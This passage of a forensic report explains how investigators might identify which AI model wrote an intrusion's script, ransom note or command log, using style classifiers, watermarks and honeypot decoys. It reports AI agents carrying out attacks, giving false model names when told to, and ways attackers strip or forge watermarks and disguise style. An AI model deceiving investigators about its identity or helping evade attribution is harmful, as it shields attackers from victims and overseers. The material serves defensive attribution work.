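The freight company can recreate some of the favourable conditions. Its investigators can list the models the attacker could plausibly have used, ask each for several hundred scripts with a similar purpose and train a classifier on those scripts. They don't know the attacker's prompt, so they would have to vary the wording of their requests. If the source model is on the list, their classifier might do much better than those in AICD Bench, but it probably wouldn't reach the 95% in the C test.

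### From a verdict to a likelihood ratio

Suppose the investigators run the script through ModernBERT and it labels the script "OpenAI". How much this should change their probabilities depends on how often the classifier gives the same label to code from other families. A confusion matrix records this, and part of the one from AICD Bench is below. Each row shows the percentage of one family's code that received each label.

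| Code written by | "OpenAI" | "Gemini" | "Gemma" | "Phi" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemini (Google) | 6.1 | 17.9 | 54 | 1.7 |
| Gemma (Google, open-weight) | 9.3 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 2.4 |
| Phi (Microsoft, open-weight) | 21.7 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 21.6 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 17.3 |

The verdict was "OpenAI" for 80.7% of OpenAI code, 21.7% of Phi code and 6.1% of Gemini code. Dividing the first figure by each of the others gives likelihood ratios of about 4 to 1 for OpenAI over Phi and about 13 to 1 for OpenAI over Gemini.

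To get a probability for OpenAI, the investigators need the same column for all 11 families. If they are sure that a model wrote the script and consider every family equally likely, each starts at about 9%. The percentages in the full column, leaving out human code, add up to 195.7, so the calculation is:

P(OpenAI | verdict "OpenAI") = 80.7 / 195.7 ≈ 41%

The classifier correctly identifies four out of five programs written by OpenAI models. However, more than half of the programs it attributes to OpenAI would actually come from the other ten model families, because the few false matches from each family add up.

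The verdict "Gemini" is better evidence, even though ModernBERT recognises only 17.9% of Gemini programs. It hardly ever labels other programs "Gemini", so the same calculation gives a 69% probability that a program with that label came from Gemini.

The verdict "Gemma" is stronger evidence for Gemini than for Gemma. About 54% of Gemini programs received it, compared with 31.4% of Gemma's own, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. With equal priors, the probability is 52% for Gemini and 30% for Gemma. The investigators could be fairly confident that a Google model had written the script, but they would not know whether Google had any records of it, since Gemma is open-weight.

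Some verdicts are mostly useful for ruling out families. A verdict of "Phi" favours Phi over Qwen by only 1.25 to 1, but it favours Phi over OpenAI by 24 to 1.

These figures illustrate the method and do not describe current models. All the OpenAI samples came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the small overlap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 code suggests that the 80.7% would not hold for later models. Investigators would have to build a new matrix from the models on their own list, using scripts like the one they found.

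They should also not enter zero for a verdict that never came up. If none of 1,000 scripts from a model received a certain verdict, the true rate of that verdict could still be as high as about 0.3%.

### Are models less distinctive than people?

A model's code may reveal less about its origin than a person's code does. Bisztray and colleagues point out that models train on overlapping collections of public code and can imitate many styles, including one another's. Chauhan and Nur suggest that models' code also looks alike because most models have a similar design and contest problems have only a few sensible solutions.

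The best results for identifying human programmers are more impressive than those for identifying models. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues matched 98% of files to the right person among 250 contest programmers, using eight training files from each. Bisztray and colleagues cite a later study that was right 92.3% of the time among 8,903 programmers. The JavaScript study needed about 2,000 programs per model to reach 86% among 20 models. DCAN's F1 was 88 with roughly 260 Java programs from each of four models.

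One way to compare these results is to count how many times the evidence must double the odds. Picking out one of 8,903 equally likely people takes about 13 doublings, compared with just over four for one of 20 models. This comparison can understate how well models can be told apart, because even a perfect score among 20 candidates could not demonstrate more than just over four doublings.

The studies also used different classifiers, and neural networks usually need more examples than the older methods. CodeBERT allows a closer comparison because researchers have tested it on both people and models:

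| Authors | Candidates | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most active contest programmers | 1,000 | 70.7% |
| Models writing JavaScript | 20 | 85.9% |
| Students, fixed exercises | 690 | 0.2% |

Picking the right candidate 70.7% of the time from 1,000 takes much more evidence than doing so 85.9% of the time from 20, so models seem less distinctive than regular contest programmers. But they were much easier to recognise than the students. CodeBERT could hardly tell the students' code apart, partly because each student had submitted so few programs.

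Models therefore write less distinctive code than experienced programmers with settled habits, but probably not less distinctive code than people in general. An attacker who assembles scripts from public examples may be harder to recognise by style than the model that another attacker uses.

Investigators trying to identify a model also have some advantages that partly make up for weaker fingerprints. They have fewer plausible candidates to consider, since most attackers probably use one of a few dozen popular models, and they can get samples cheaply. Bisztray and colleagues spent about $350 to generate their entire dataset.

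These fingerprints may not last. Tihanyi and colleagues warn that models could become more alike as more of their training code is written by models. They still expect differences in architecture and in how models split text into tokens to keep them distinguishable to some degree. New versions will also replace the ones that investigators have sampled, so the comparison data will need regular updating.

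### How real attack code differs

The benchmarks mostly consist of complete programs that one model wrote in response to one request. Code that investigators recover from an intrusion may have a more complicated history.

An attacker may have edited the model's code or added it to an existing tool. AICD Bench covers this in a task where classifiers sort programs into human, AI, hybrid and adversarial code. A person started each hybrid program, and a model rewrote or completed it. One classifier, ModernBERT, recognised only 39.1% of hybrid programs and labelled 58.1% of them as fully AI-written. Most of the errors involved programs from a dataset not used in training.

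The hybrid task does not test whether the model can be identified, but mixed authorship should make that harder too. Part of the file reflects someone else's habits, and a classifier that must give one answer for the whole file can't show that only one function came from a model. Investigators could examine each function separately, but each would provide less evidence.

A second model may also have rewritten the first one's code. Bisztray and colleagues cite a study in which the F1 score for distinguishing AI code from human code fell from 0.95 to 0.65 after such rewriting. If DeepSeek wrote a script and Claude tidied it up, both are source models for parts of it, and a classifier trained on code that had not been rewritten may attribute it to either model or to neither.

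The adversarial programs in AICD Bench came from models that researchers had prompted or trained to write like people. ModernBERT classified 72.2% of them correctly, but its training data included programs of that kind. Neither the C study nor the JavaScript study tested deliberate disguise. In research on human authors that Bisztray and colleagues cite, deliberate edits misled two leading classifiers in 99% of attempts.

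All the accuracy figures above for individual models come from source code, whereas attackers often leave only compiled programs, which lack the comments that were useful in these tests. Caliskan and colleagues showed that some of a human programmer's style survives compilation. The JavaScript results give some reason to expect the same of models, because accuracy stayed high after the original names were removed. But a compiler changes a program's structure far more than a tool that shortens names does.

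The benchmark programs also differ from malware in purpose, since they were written to sort lists, run web services and solve practice problems. Bisztray and colleagues list a collection of about 3,600 malware samples from 12 hacking groups, but its labels identify the groups, so it can't be used to test model attribution. Researchers would need attack code whose source model they knew for certain. They could ask models to write it, but models often refuse such requests, and the ones that comply may not be those that attackers use. Harmless scripts for scanning networks or testing logins would be easier to collect, and researchers could edit and compile them before the test. Until someone measures accuracy on code of that kind, the freight company's investigators should treat likelihood ratios from ordinary programs as probably too high.

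## Laboratory tests on prose, and marks inserted on purpose

Intrusions leave prose as well as code. The freight company has a ransom note, and other victims have phishing messages or negotiation transcripts. Investigators who gain access to an attacker's server may also find summaries of stolen data and reports an agent wrote for its operator.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most varied tests on prose. The team collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. A classifier trained on 10,000 answers per model identified the source of the remaining answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Among four small open-weight models from different families, accuracy was 96.3%. Models from the same family were much harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of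 Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Much of the fingerprint is in the choice of words. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Formatting also helps identify the model. With every word blanked out and only the headings, lists, bold type and similar elements left, accuracy in telling the five chat models apart was still 73.1%.

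Sun and colleagues also altered the texts, using GPT-4o mini for the paraphrases, translations and summaries:

| Version of the text | Five chat models | Four open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% |
| By guessing | 20% | 25% |

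These results are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers trained a new classifier on each kind of altered text. An investigator would have to know or guess that the attacker had paraphrased a note, and then paraphrase the training samples in the same way. Attribution also became less accurate when the classifier was applied to a different language family or script, according to a study of machine-written text in 18 languages reviewed in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025).

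Changing the topic reduced accuracy less. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on answers to one collection of prompts and tested them on answers to another, and accuracy among the four open-weight models stayed between 88% and 99%. But all the collections contained fairly ordinary chatbot material, so extortion would be a bigger change of topic.

### Assigned roles and conversations

An agent's reports to its operator usually follow a set format, which might hide the differences between models. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, tested a similar situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed political statements in an assigned role, under the same instructions. A small classifier then assigned each analysis to one of these four models or to "unknown", a class of texts from Qwen and Llama models. After training on analyses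 of 55 statements, it had a macro-F1 of 0.978 on analyses of 24 new ones. The models had kept their habits despite the set format; GPT-5.2, for instance, repeatedly used the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

The training data appear to have included texts labeled "unknown", so although that class resembles an open-set test, the result doesn't show that the classifier would reject text from a model absent from the training data.

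Dietrich's results also suggest that investigators may not need many samples. About 440 training texts were enough for a macro-F1 of 0.977 on statements not used in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given 40 labelled examples and no special training, reached 0.996 among the four named models. Llama 3.3 scored 0.387 in the same test, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

A ransom negotiation is closer to the conversations in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026). A small Qwen model chatted with agents built on six models, including the same Qwen model, about subjects such as customer service and negotiation. The conversations typically contained about five replies from the agent, some 600 tokens in all. A classifier using word frequencies and simple measures of style identified the agent's model 98% of the time. It even distinguished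 between two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS with 95% accuracy.

White and colleagues also tried to link conversations without identifying the model. Their system tests whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt (the standing instructions its operator wrote). Given one pair from the same agent and one from different agents, it scored the first pair higher about 77% of the time. With 50 conversations per agent, the figure rose to 94%. In a separate test, using another model to paraphrase every reply lowered the figure by about ten percentage points.

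The figure was 81% on real conversations with suspected scammers, after the researchers removed repeated messages. They could not test model attribution on those conversations because nobody knew which models the scammers had used. Linking could still help the freight company. If another victim has a similar negotiation transcript, investigators may be able to connect the two cases even if they can't name the model behind either.

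### What a short ransom note can support

A short text can be strong evidence of which model wrote it if it reaches the investigator unaltered. Sun and colleagues told their four open-weight models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and accuracy in identifying the model was still 93%. If the errors are spread evenly over the other three models, each wrong model is named about 2.3% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of the named model over any one of the others is then 93 divided by 2.3, or about 40.

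That ratio applies only to models on the list. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues left one model out of the training data and recorded which model the classifier named instead. When they left out Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Even if it labelled every ChatGPT answer correctly, it would be only 1.2 times as likely to name ChatGPT for a ChatGPT answer as for a Grok answer.

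Models can also pick up each other's style in training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart then fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. An attacker running an open-weight model trained on ChatGPT's answers might therefore leave a note whose style points to OpenAI.

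An attacker may write a ransom note by pasting a payment address and a deadline into a template that has circulated for years, and those sentences reveal nothing about the model. The freight company's note is better evidence than most, because its summary of the company's stolen data and legal exposure must have been new. Investigators could ask each candidate model to summarise similar invented data, then compare the results with only that part of the note. Models are less likely to refuse this request than one for a ransom note.

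A match would then be a reason to contact one provider first, or to give more weight to an attribution that other evidence already supported, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation. Mikros points out that US federal judges consider a technique's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. An error rate measured on chatbot answers doesn't carry over to a note that a criminal has edited.

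### A secret list of words

Unlike style, which is a by-product of training, a watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds on purpose, and it can be detected with a known error rate. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed one of the simplest methods, which makes the model favour words on a secret list.

Before the model chooses each word, the software combines a secret key with the previous word to divide the vocabulary into two parts, one of which is the list. It then makes the listed words slightly more likely. The list changes from one word to the next, so a reader sees no obvious favourites. Someone with the key can later reconstruct the list at every position and count how many of the words were on it. (In practice the software works with tokens.) The test statistic is

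z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of listed words in the text, T is the total number of words, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the list. The numerator is the amount by which G exceeds the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation.

Suppose half the vocabulary is on the list and the text has 200 words. Unmarked text should contain about 100 listed words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. About one unmarked text in 75,000 would reach 130 by chance. The calculation assumes that each word is independent of the others, so the detector should count a repeated phrase only once.

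Short texts give weaker results. If the model chooses listed words 65% of the time, as in this example, a text of 50 words has an expected z of only 2.1. Unmarked text would score at least that high about one time in 60.

Editing weakens the mark more than the number of changed words suggests, because each replacement also changes the list for the next word. If someone replaces a quarter of the 200 words at random, only about 56% of positions keep both the original word and the one before it. The expected count falls from 130 to about 117, and z falls to 2.4.

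Providers now use related methods that don't favour particular words on average. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When two words such as "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, the choice normally depends on a random number. With the watermark, it depends on the key and the few words before it. Each word still appears about as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether a text's word choices match it.

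OpenAI's method, textGrain, still leaves some of the choice to chance. Its first author, Li Xiang, gave a simplified example in an interview with 樊 (Fan Xiaoli, 2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. A model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold" might choose "warm" 70% of the time under half of the possible keys and 30% under the other half. Averaged over all the keys, the two words remain equally likely, but a detector that has the key can look for the bias it produces.

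OpenAI's tests show the same effects of length and editing as the arithmetic above. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, with a target of 1% false alarms. In a test of editing, also at 400 tokens, the detection rate fell from 92% before any changes to 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% after they replaced 25%.

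### Why code has less room for a mark

A watermark can only go where more than one word would do. It can't go after "2 + 2 =", to use Anthropic's example, because the next token has to be 4. Code contains many places with no real choice, because a different symbol would often break the program. Anthropic therefore expects code to carry less of a watermark than most prose, and mainly where the choice is arbitrary, as in comments.

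With the list method, the effect can be large. Suppose a script has 200 tokens and only 40 of them allow a real choice. The model picks listed tokens at 65% of those 40 positions, which gives 26. The other 160 tokens are forced, and half of them are on the list by chance, which gives 80. The total of 106 listed tokens produces a z of only 0.85. With the same mix, the script would need about 5,000 tokens to reach a z of 4.2, 25 times as many as the prose. If the detector could recognise and skip the forced tokens, the script would need about 1,000 tokens in total.

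Mathematics has a similar shortage of free choices, and Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rates were "substantially lower" there than for prose.

The freight company's script still has its tidy comments, which are the most likely place to find a mark. An attacker who deleted the comments and renamed the variables would remove many of the free choices that can carry a mark, and the program might work exactly as before. In the JavaScript tests, shortening the names lowered a style classifier's accuracy by only a few percentage points, so style may survive some code changes that a watermark would not.

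### A keyed mark compared with style

A watermark's main advantage is that its false-alarm rate doesn't depend on a list of rival models. Text from a person, DeepSeek or a model nobody has heard of should match Anthropic's key only by chance. A style classifier lacks this advantage, as the Grok example showed.

OpenAI's figures give a likelihood ratio of 95 (0.95 / 0.01) for a positive result on an unedited 400-token passage, meaning that the result is 95 times as likely if a marked OpenAI model wrote the passage as if the text is unmarked. A negative result favours an unmarked source by about 20 to 1. If someone swaps a quarter of the words, a positive result still favours a marked source by 17 to 1, but a negative one favours an unmarked source by only 1.2 to 1. Finding a mark is therefore useful evidence even in a heavily edited note, but failing to find one means little unless investigators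 know the text is intact.

A lower false-alarm rate makes a positive result much stronger evidence. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% with 0.1% false alarms, so a marked text is more than 900 times as likely to be flagged as an unmarked one. Using several detectors raises the chance of a false match. Five independent detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false match for about 5% of unmarked texts.

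Some providers have published much less about their error rates. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had given no rates for false alarms or missed marks. Without those rates, an investigator can't convert a positive result for Claude into a likelihood ratio.

Even a correct match may not identify the model that composed the text. A translation by Claude carries Claude's mark because Claude chose every word. If an attacker drafts a note with DeepSeek and has Claude translate it, the mark would lead investigators to Anthropic, which would have a record of the translation but not of the original request. An attacker could also do this to mislead investigators, or forge a mark outright. A study for the European Commission (2026) lists how hard a mark is to learn and forge among its criteria for judging these techniques. As with the copied header in Olympic Destroyer, a 1% chance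 of a planted mark would limit the likelihood ratio to about 100, however low the false-alarm rate.

Investigators also need the provider's help, because only someone with the key can run the test. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to eligible organisations, including law enforcement, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. The freight company may therefore have to go through the police. Neither provider's mark identifies the user, so investigators would still need the provider's records to trace the account.

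### Who marks text now

Marking has spread quickly because, since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives 2 December as the deadline for older models.

Anthropic has the widest coverage among the providers that have published details. It marks text from its current models worldwide, including text generated in Claude Code or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The marked models include Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, along with some released before August. The mark may be missing from Claude Sonnet 4.6's output if the user changes the settings that control randomness.

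Google watermarks text from Gemini with SynthID. According to a reply in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, this includes text from the API and from Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The reply corrects an earlier one that said otherwise, so investigators should ask Google to confirm that the watermark was in use for the model and date in question.

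OpenAI's coverage is narrower. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, describes a phased introduction. Rijo reports that the company planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex within weeks, but only for users in the EU. Customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models can turn marking on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default, and an attacker with an OpenAI key would have no reason to turn it on.

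Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere have signed the EU's code of practice on marking, and Meta declined to, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka. A signature commits a company to the code but doesn't establish that a particular text carries a mark. The code also leaves out texts of fewer than 200 tokens, as the United Nations University points out, and that limit would exclude many ransom notes.

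Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) describes a different approach in China, where a national standard requires visible labels on AI-generated text. An attacker can delete these labels.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in marking text. The methods described here add the mark while the software selects words, and someone who runs a model on their own hardware controls that software and can skip the step. If the freight company's note came from such a model, every provider's detector could correctly find no mark, and the investigators would have to rely on the note's style.

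## Tests on AI agents in action

The freight company's log of about 3,000 commands contains almost no prose, so it has little room for a watermark or a writing style. But it records many of the intruder's choices, including which tool it tried first, what it did when a command failed and how long it paused between steps. If a model made those choices, they may help to identify it.

Researchers can gather this kind of evidence by passive observation, recording what an agent does while it works on its own task. They can also use active probing, giving the agent something that different models respond to differently, such as a multiple-choice question or a test that fails halfway through a job. A probe usually produces more evidence per interaction, but somebody must prepare it before the agent arrives.

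An agent's harness determines which tools the model has, may shorten or alter their output before the model reads it, and may stop a command that runs too long. A habit in the log may therefore come from the harness and be little help in identifying the model.

### Clicks, pauses and shell commands

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested passive observation of AI agents browsing the web. Fourteen models looked up answers on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon through the same harness, while a script in the pages recorded every click, scroll and key press and its timing. A classifier then identified the model from these records. On every set of tasks, most models had an F1 score above 70%, where guessing would give about 7%. Scores ranged from 45% for a GLM model on one shopping test to 96% for Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of questions.

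When the researchers trained the classifier on one harness and tested it on another, its performance fell almost to chance. Training on both harnesses brought macro-F1 back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier had learned to recognise a model in a particular harness. An investigator who doesn't know which harness the attacker used would therefore need samples of every plausible combination of model and harness, or 60 sets for 15 models and four harnesses.

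Timing was the most informative evidence. Random delays between actions made the classifier less accurate, but training it on delayed records restored most of its accuracy, and it then relied more on features such as where the agent clicked. An investigator would have to know about the delays before retraining the classifier this way, as with paraphrased prose.

A company could collect this evidence only if it had put such a script on its website before the attack and the agent used a browser. Ordinary server logs show which pages a visitor requested but not where the visitor clicked.

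Records of shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, are more likely to exist after an attack. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, which uses these commands to identify an attacking agent's model family. Trace was right in 98% of sessions on a honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract intruders. This test is the closest to what the freight company could do with its log, but it had only seven candidates, one from each family, and a single scenario. The browsing results suggest that a change of harness could lower the accuracy considerably. The company's investigators could get comparable logs by building a copy of part of its network and having the candidate models attack it, although some models would refuse.

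### Network traffic and the harness

An agent's network connections reveal more about its harness than about its model. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had six web agents visit the same seven test pages 30 times each. Three were the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents, each running its own company's model. The other three were the open-source harnesses AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, all running GPT-5.4-mini.

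The researchers recorded the timing of requests, the technical details of the encrypted connection, the headers (information that a browser sends with each request) and the agent's behaviour on the page. They also collected records from people and older web crawlers. A classifier identified the visitor 86% of the time from timing, 77% from connection details and 82% from headers. It identified all the agents and people correctly from their behaviour on the page.

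The three open-source harnesses ran the same model, so any consistent difference between them must have come from the software or the computer it ran on. Browser Use, for example, sent 89% of its requests with combinations of header values that no real browser would produce. Skyvern filled in forms without pressing any keys. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents had nearly identical connections, and the classifier never recognised Gemini from connection details alone. Behaviour on the page did separate these three, but each had its own model and its own harness, so the test can't show whether the model or the harness was responsible.

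The perfect score also depended on pages that the researchers had designed to bring out differences, and every agent had the same instructions. When the classifier had only the first three requests, its macro-F1 was a little over 0.6.

Victims may already have some of this evidence, because many web servers log at least a few headers. But an agent that attacks through the command line may leave headers that come from neither the model nor the harness. In one test attack that Pasquini and colleagues recorded, every request came from curl, a common program that people also use to fetch web pages.

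### Decoys that draw out a name

A victim can choose what an attacker finds, even though it can't question the model behind the attack. Pasquini and colleagues built honeypots that offer an attacking agent bait, such as fake login credentials, in return for information that helps to identify it. They call the system Shibboleth, after the biblical story in which a speaker's pronunciation of that word revealed his origin. The defender sees only the requests that reach the honeypot and the commands that run on it, not the agent's reasoning or the attacker's computer.

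Two of the decoys collect the agent's model name and a writing sample. One poses as a server that provides tools to agents, and the other as a desk that approves changes to computer systems. To connect, the agent must state which model it runs on, which the decoy presents as a routine technical setting. To get credentials, it must then write several short texts, such as a log entry or a risk assessment. Shibboleth measures how often short sequences of letters occur in these texts and picks the candidate model whose earlier texts have the most similar frequencies. With an early version of the tool server, Kimi K3 had written five texts and received the credentials about a minute after its first request.

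The researchers tested 15 models, mostly in three general-purpose harnesses: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. Each agent had one of seven goals, such as stealing credentials or getting in unnoticed. Few of the strongest proprietary models took part, because their safeguards block such tasks. The system named the right model in the following shares of runs:

| Evidence used | Tool server | Change desk |
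|---|---|---|
| Stated name only | 88% | 90% |
| Writing only, familiar goal and harness | 45% | 54% |
| Writing only, goal not in training | 36% | 54% |
| Writing only, harness not in training | 41% | 51% |
| Stated name, or writing if no valid name | 90–91% | 92% |
| Guessing | 7% | 7% |

Nearly all of the combined accuracy comes from the stated name. The writing is weaker evidence but still useful. Its accuracy of 36% to 54% gives a likelihood ratio of about 8 to 16 for the predicted model over any other, if the errors are spread evenly over the other 14 models. Accuracy also fell much less under a new harness for writing than for clicks and pauses, although the training data in this test covered two other harnesses instead of one.

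In about a third of the runs, the agent gave at least one false model name, usually that of a retired model. Thirteen of the 15 models at some point gave the name of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an investigator who finds that name in a log learns almost nothing about the source model. The first name an agent gave was correct in 76% of runs. Shibboleth ignores a list of common false names and takes the first plausible name that remains, which was correct in 89% of runs.

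An attacker can defeat this by telling the agent to lie about which model it is. In a smaller test, the researchers instructed six models to give one of three false names, and the agents obeyed in 92% of runs. The accuracy of the stated name fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identification from writing fell only from 81% to 77%. Pasquini and colleagues suggest accepting a stated name only if Shibboleth has writing samples from that model, which raised overall accuracy from 8% to 79%. But this worked because Shibboleth had no samples from the models behind the three false names. An attacker who chose the name of a model it did have samples from would still mislead the system. It would be safer to compare the stated name with the writing every time and treat a mismatch as a possible false flag.

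The researchers also hid a direct instruction telling the agent to report its model. The agent gave the true name in none of 30 runs, compared with 14 of 15 for the disguised technical setting. Every agent that received the instruction recognised it as attempted manipulation, and many concluded that they were in a trap. An obvious probe can therefore alert the attacker without identifying the model.

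### Separating the harness from the model

A fourth decoy identifies the harness without relying on names or writing. Harnesses differ in how they hide passwords from the model, how long they let a command run, and whether they run several commands at once. The decoy includes ordinary-looking steps whose outcomes depend on these settings, so each outcome rules out some harnesses.

This method identified the right harness in 92% of runs across Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code. Three of the six failures came from sessions of only four to six requests, too few to give a clear result. In the other three, the model's own choices, such as running one command at a time, were mistaken for settings of another harness. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test could not fully separate the harness's effects from the model's. However, the researchers wrote the rules beforehand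 from the harnesses' known default settings, so the rules were not fitted to Opus's behaviour.

These decoys would help the freight company only if they were in place before the intruder passed through, and if the intruder found one and wanted what it offered. Staff who discovered an intrusion in progress might still have time to add one. After the attack, a new decoy would help only if the attacker came back.

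### Questions with no right answer

*CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) replaces the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors with multiple-choice questions about preferences. Individual models are surprisingly consistent in their answers. When the researchers asked 20 times for a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 always chose blue, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen 3.7 Flash always chose red.

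The wording of a question strongly affects which answers models choose. Asked to pick Africa's most iconic animal from six options, four models all chose the lion. When asked simply to pick an African animal from the same six, Claude Sonnet 5 picked the elephant in 18 of 20 trials, GPT-5.6 Luna always picked the giraffe, and Kimi K2.6 still picked the lion.

CAPTA multiplies the likelihoods of the answers, following Bayes' rule for independent evidence. It adds 1 to every count so that no answer has a probability of zero. With the 20 trials above and six options, the probability of picking the elephant is (18 + 1) / (20 + 6), or 73%, for Claude and 1/26, or about 4%, for GPT. The answer "elephant" therefore favours Claude over GPT by 19 to 1.

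Among 25 models, CAPTA identified the right one 91.7% of the time with five questions and 99.0% of the time with ten. With 21 questions, accuracy was at least 99% for every model. Closely related models were the hardest to tell apart. With ten questions, CAPTA mistook Grok 4.5 for Grok 4.6, or the reverse, about 5% of the time.

The method can usually identify the model regardless of the harness. The researchers ran seven of the models in four harnesses and compared the answers with a single set of reference data. Accuracy averaged 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30. The main exception was OpenClaw, which warns the model that outside content is untrusted and may have changed the models' choices by doing so. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy in OpenClaw was 67.1% with ten answers, compared with at least 90% in the other harnesses, and rose to 96.5% with 30. Such a warning can shift several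 answers at once, so the multiplication may overstate the evidence in ten answers.

Yan and colleagues also asked all 25 models what they were. Only 8% of the answers were correct, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself GPT-4o mini every time. But the agents in the Shibboleth tests usually gave the right name, probably because an agent can find the model's name in its harness's settings and a model on its own can't. If so, the name an agent gives, like the word "Opus" in the freight company's configuration file, shows only which model the attacker requested.

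The CAPTA paper presents the technique as a risk to agents' users, since a dishonest website could choose an attack to suit the visiting agent's model. A defender could use the same questions, but would have to put them on a login page or other service before the attack. None of the agents tested refused to answer, but they were checking the weather. An agent trying to break in might look for a way around the page instead.

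### When the examiner can set the task

An examiner who gives the agent its instructions can test how it goes about a task as well as which options it tends to choose. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, designed three small programming tasks, each in two versions. One shows whether the agent checks its own work. Another includes a temporary test failure to show whether the agent retries immediately or looks for the cause. The third sometimes includes a test that contradicts the user's instructions.

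Agents can fix the same bug in different ways. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the file before replying, and MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the tests. The researchers turned six such runs, one for each version of each task, into 272 measurements and compared them with earlier results from 24 models. They identified the right model 91.4% of the time in OpenCode, 96.3% in mini-swe-agent and 98.9% in OpenHands.

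These figures are for identifying the model when the harness is known. The researchers collected separate reference data for each harness and did not test an unknown one. Zhao, Wu and Zhang take a related approach in *AgentTrace* (2026). They give agents text that is hard to copy correctly into a tool and identify the model from how it repairs the resulting errors.

Free questioning makes it easier to collect more evidence, but the service's hidden instructions can still mislead the examiner. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, hid 12 models behind 18 different sets of instructions, for services such as a shopping assistant or a medical adviser. Their method compares each service with 27 candidate models:

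1. It asks the service a question on its own subject and puts the same question to every candidate.
2. It gives the candidates the first part of the service's answer and compares their continuations with the rest.
3. It asks the service and the candidates a follow-up question about that answer.

The method selects the candidate with the most similar responses. With one starting question, it was right 56% to 66% of the time, depending on the question. With three, it was right 80.6% of the time, and the true model was among the top three candidates in 90.3% of cases. It also traced two fine-tuned Llama models to their parent in eight of 12 tests.

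The hidden instructions and the harness can have a large effect on accuracy. LLMmap, an earlier method that sends a fixed list of questions, had identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. In the tests by Li and colleagues, it was right only 36.6% of the time when its reference data came from a single general instruction. Wang and colleagues found it was right 45% to 57% of the time in their three coding harnesses. Both groups were comparing LLMmap with their own methods, but the drop is large enough to suggest that accuracy on a plain chatbot is a poor guide to accuracy on an agent.

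A victim can't give orders to an intruder's agent, so none of these methods works during an attack. But the freight company's investigators have the reseller's address from the configuration file. They could open their own account and test how often the reseller supplies a different model when a customer asks for Opus, which would help them decide how far to trust the word "Opus" in the file. The test would not establish which model wrote the script, because the reseller may have changed models since the attack or may send different customers to different models.

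The second step of AdaptPrint needs less access than the others. Investigators could give each candidate the first half of the ransom note and see which continuation comes closest to the second half. In the laboratory, this step alone was right 66.2% of the time, but that test used three complete, unedited answers from each service.

### Models that are not on the list

All the accuracy figures above come from closed-set tests, except those from attempts to trace fine-tuned models. Open-set tests usually return "unknown" when the best match scores below a threshold.

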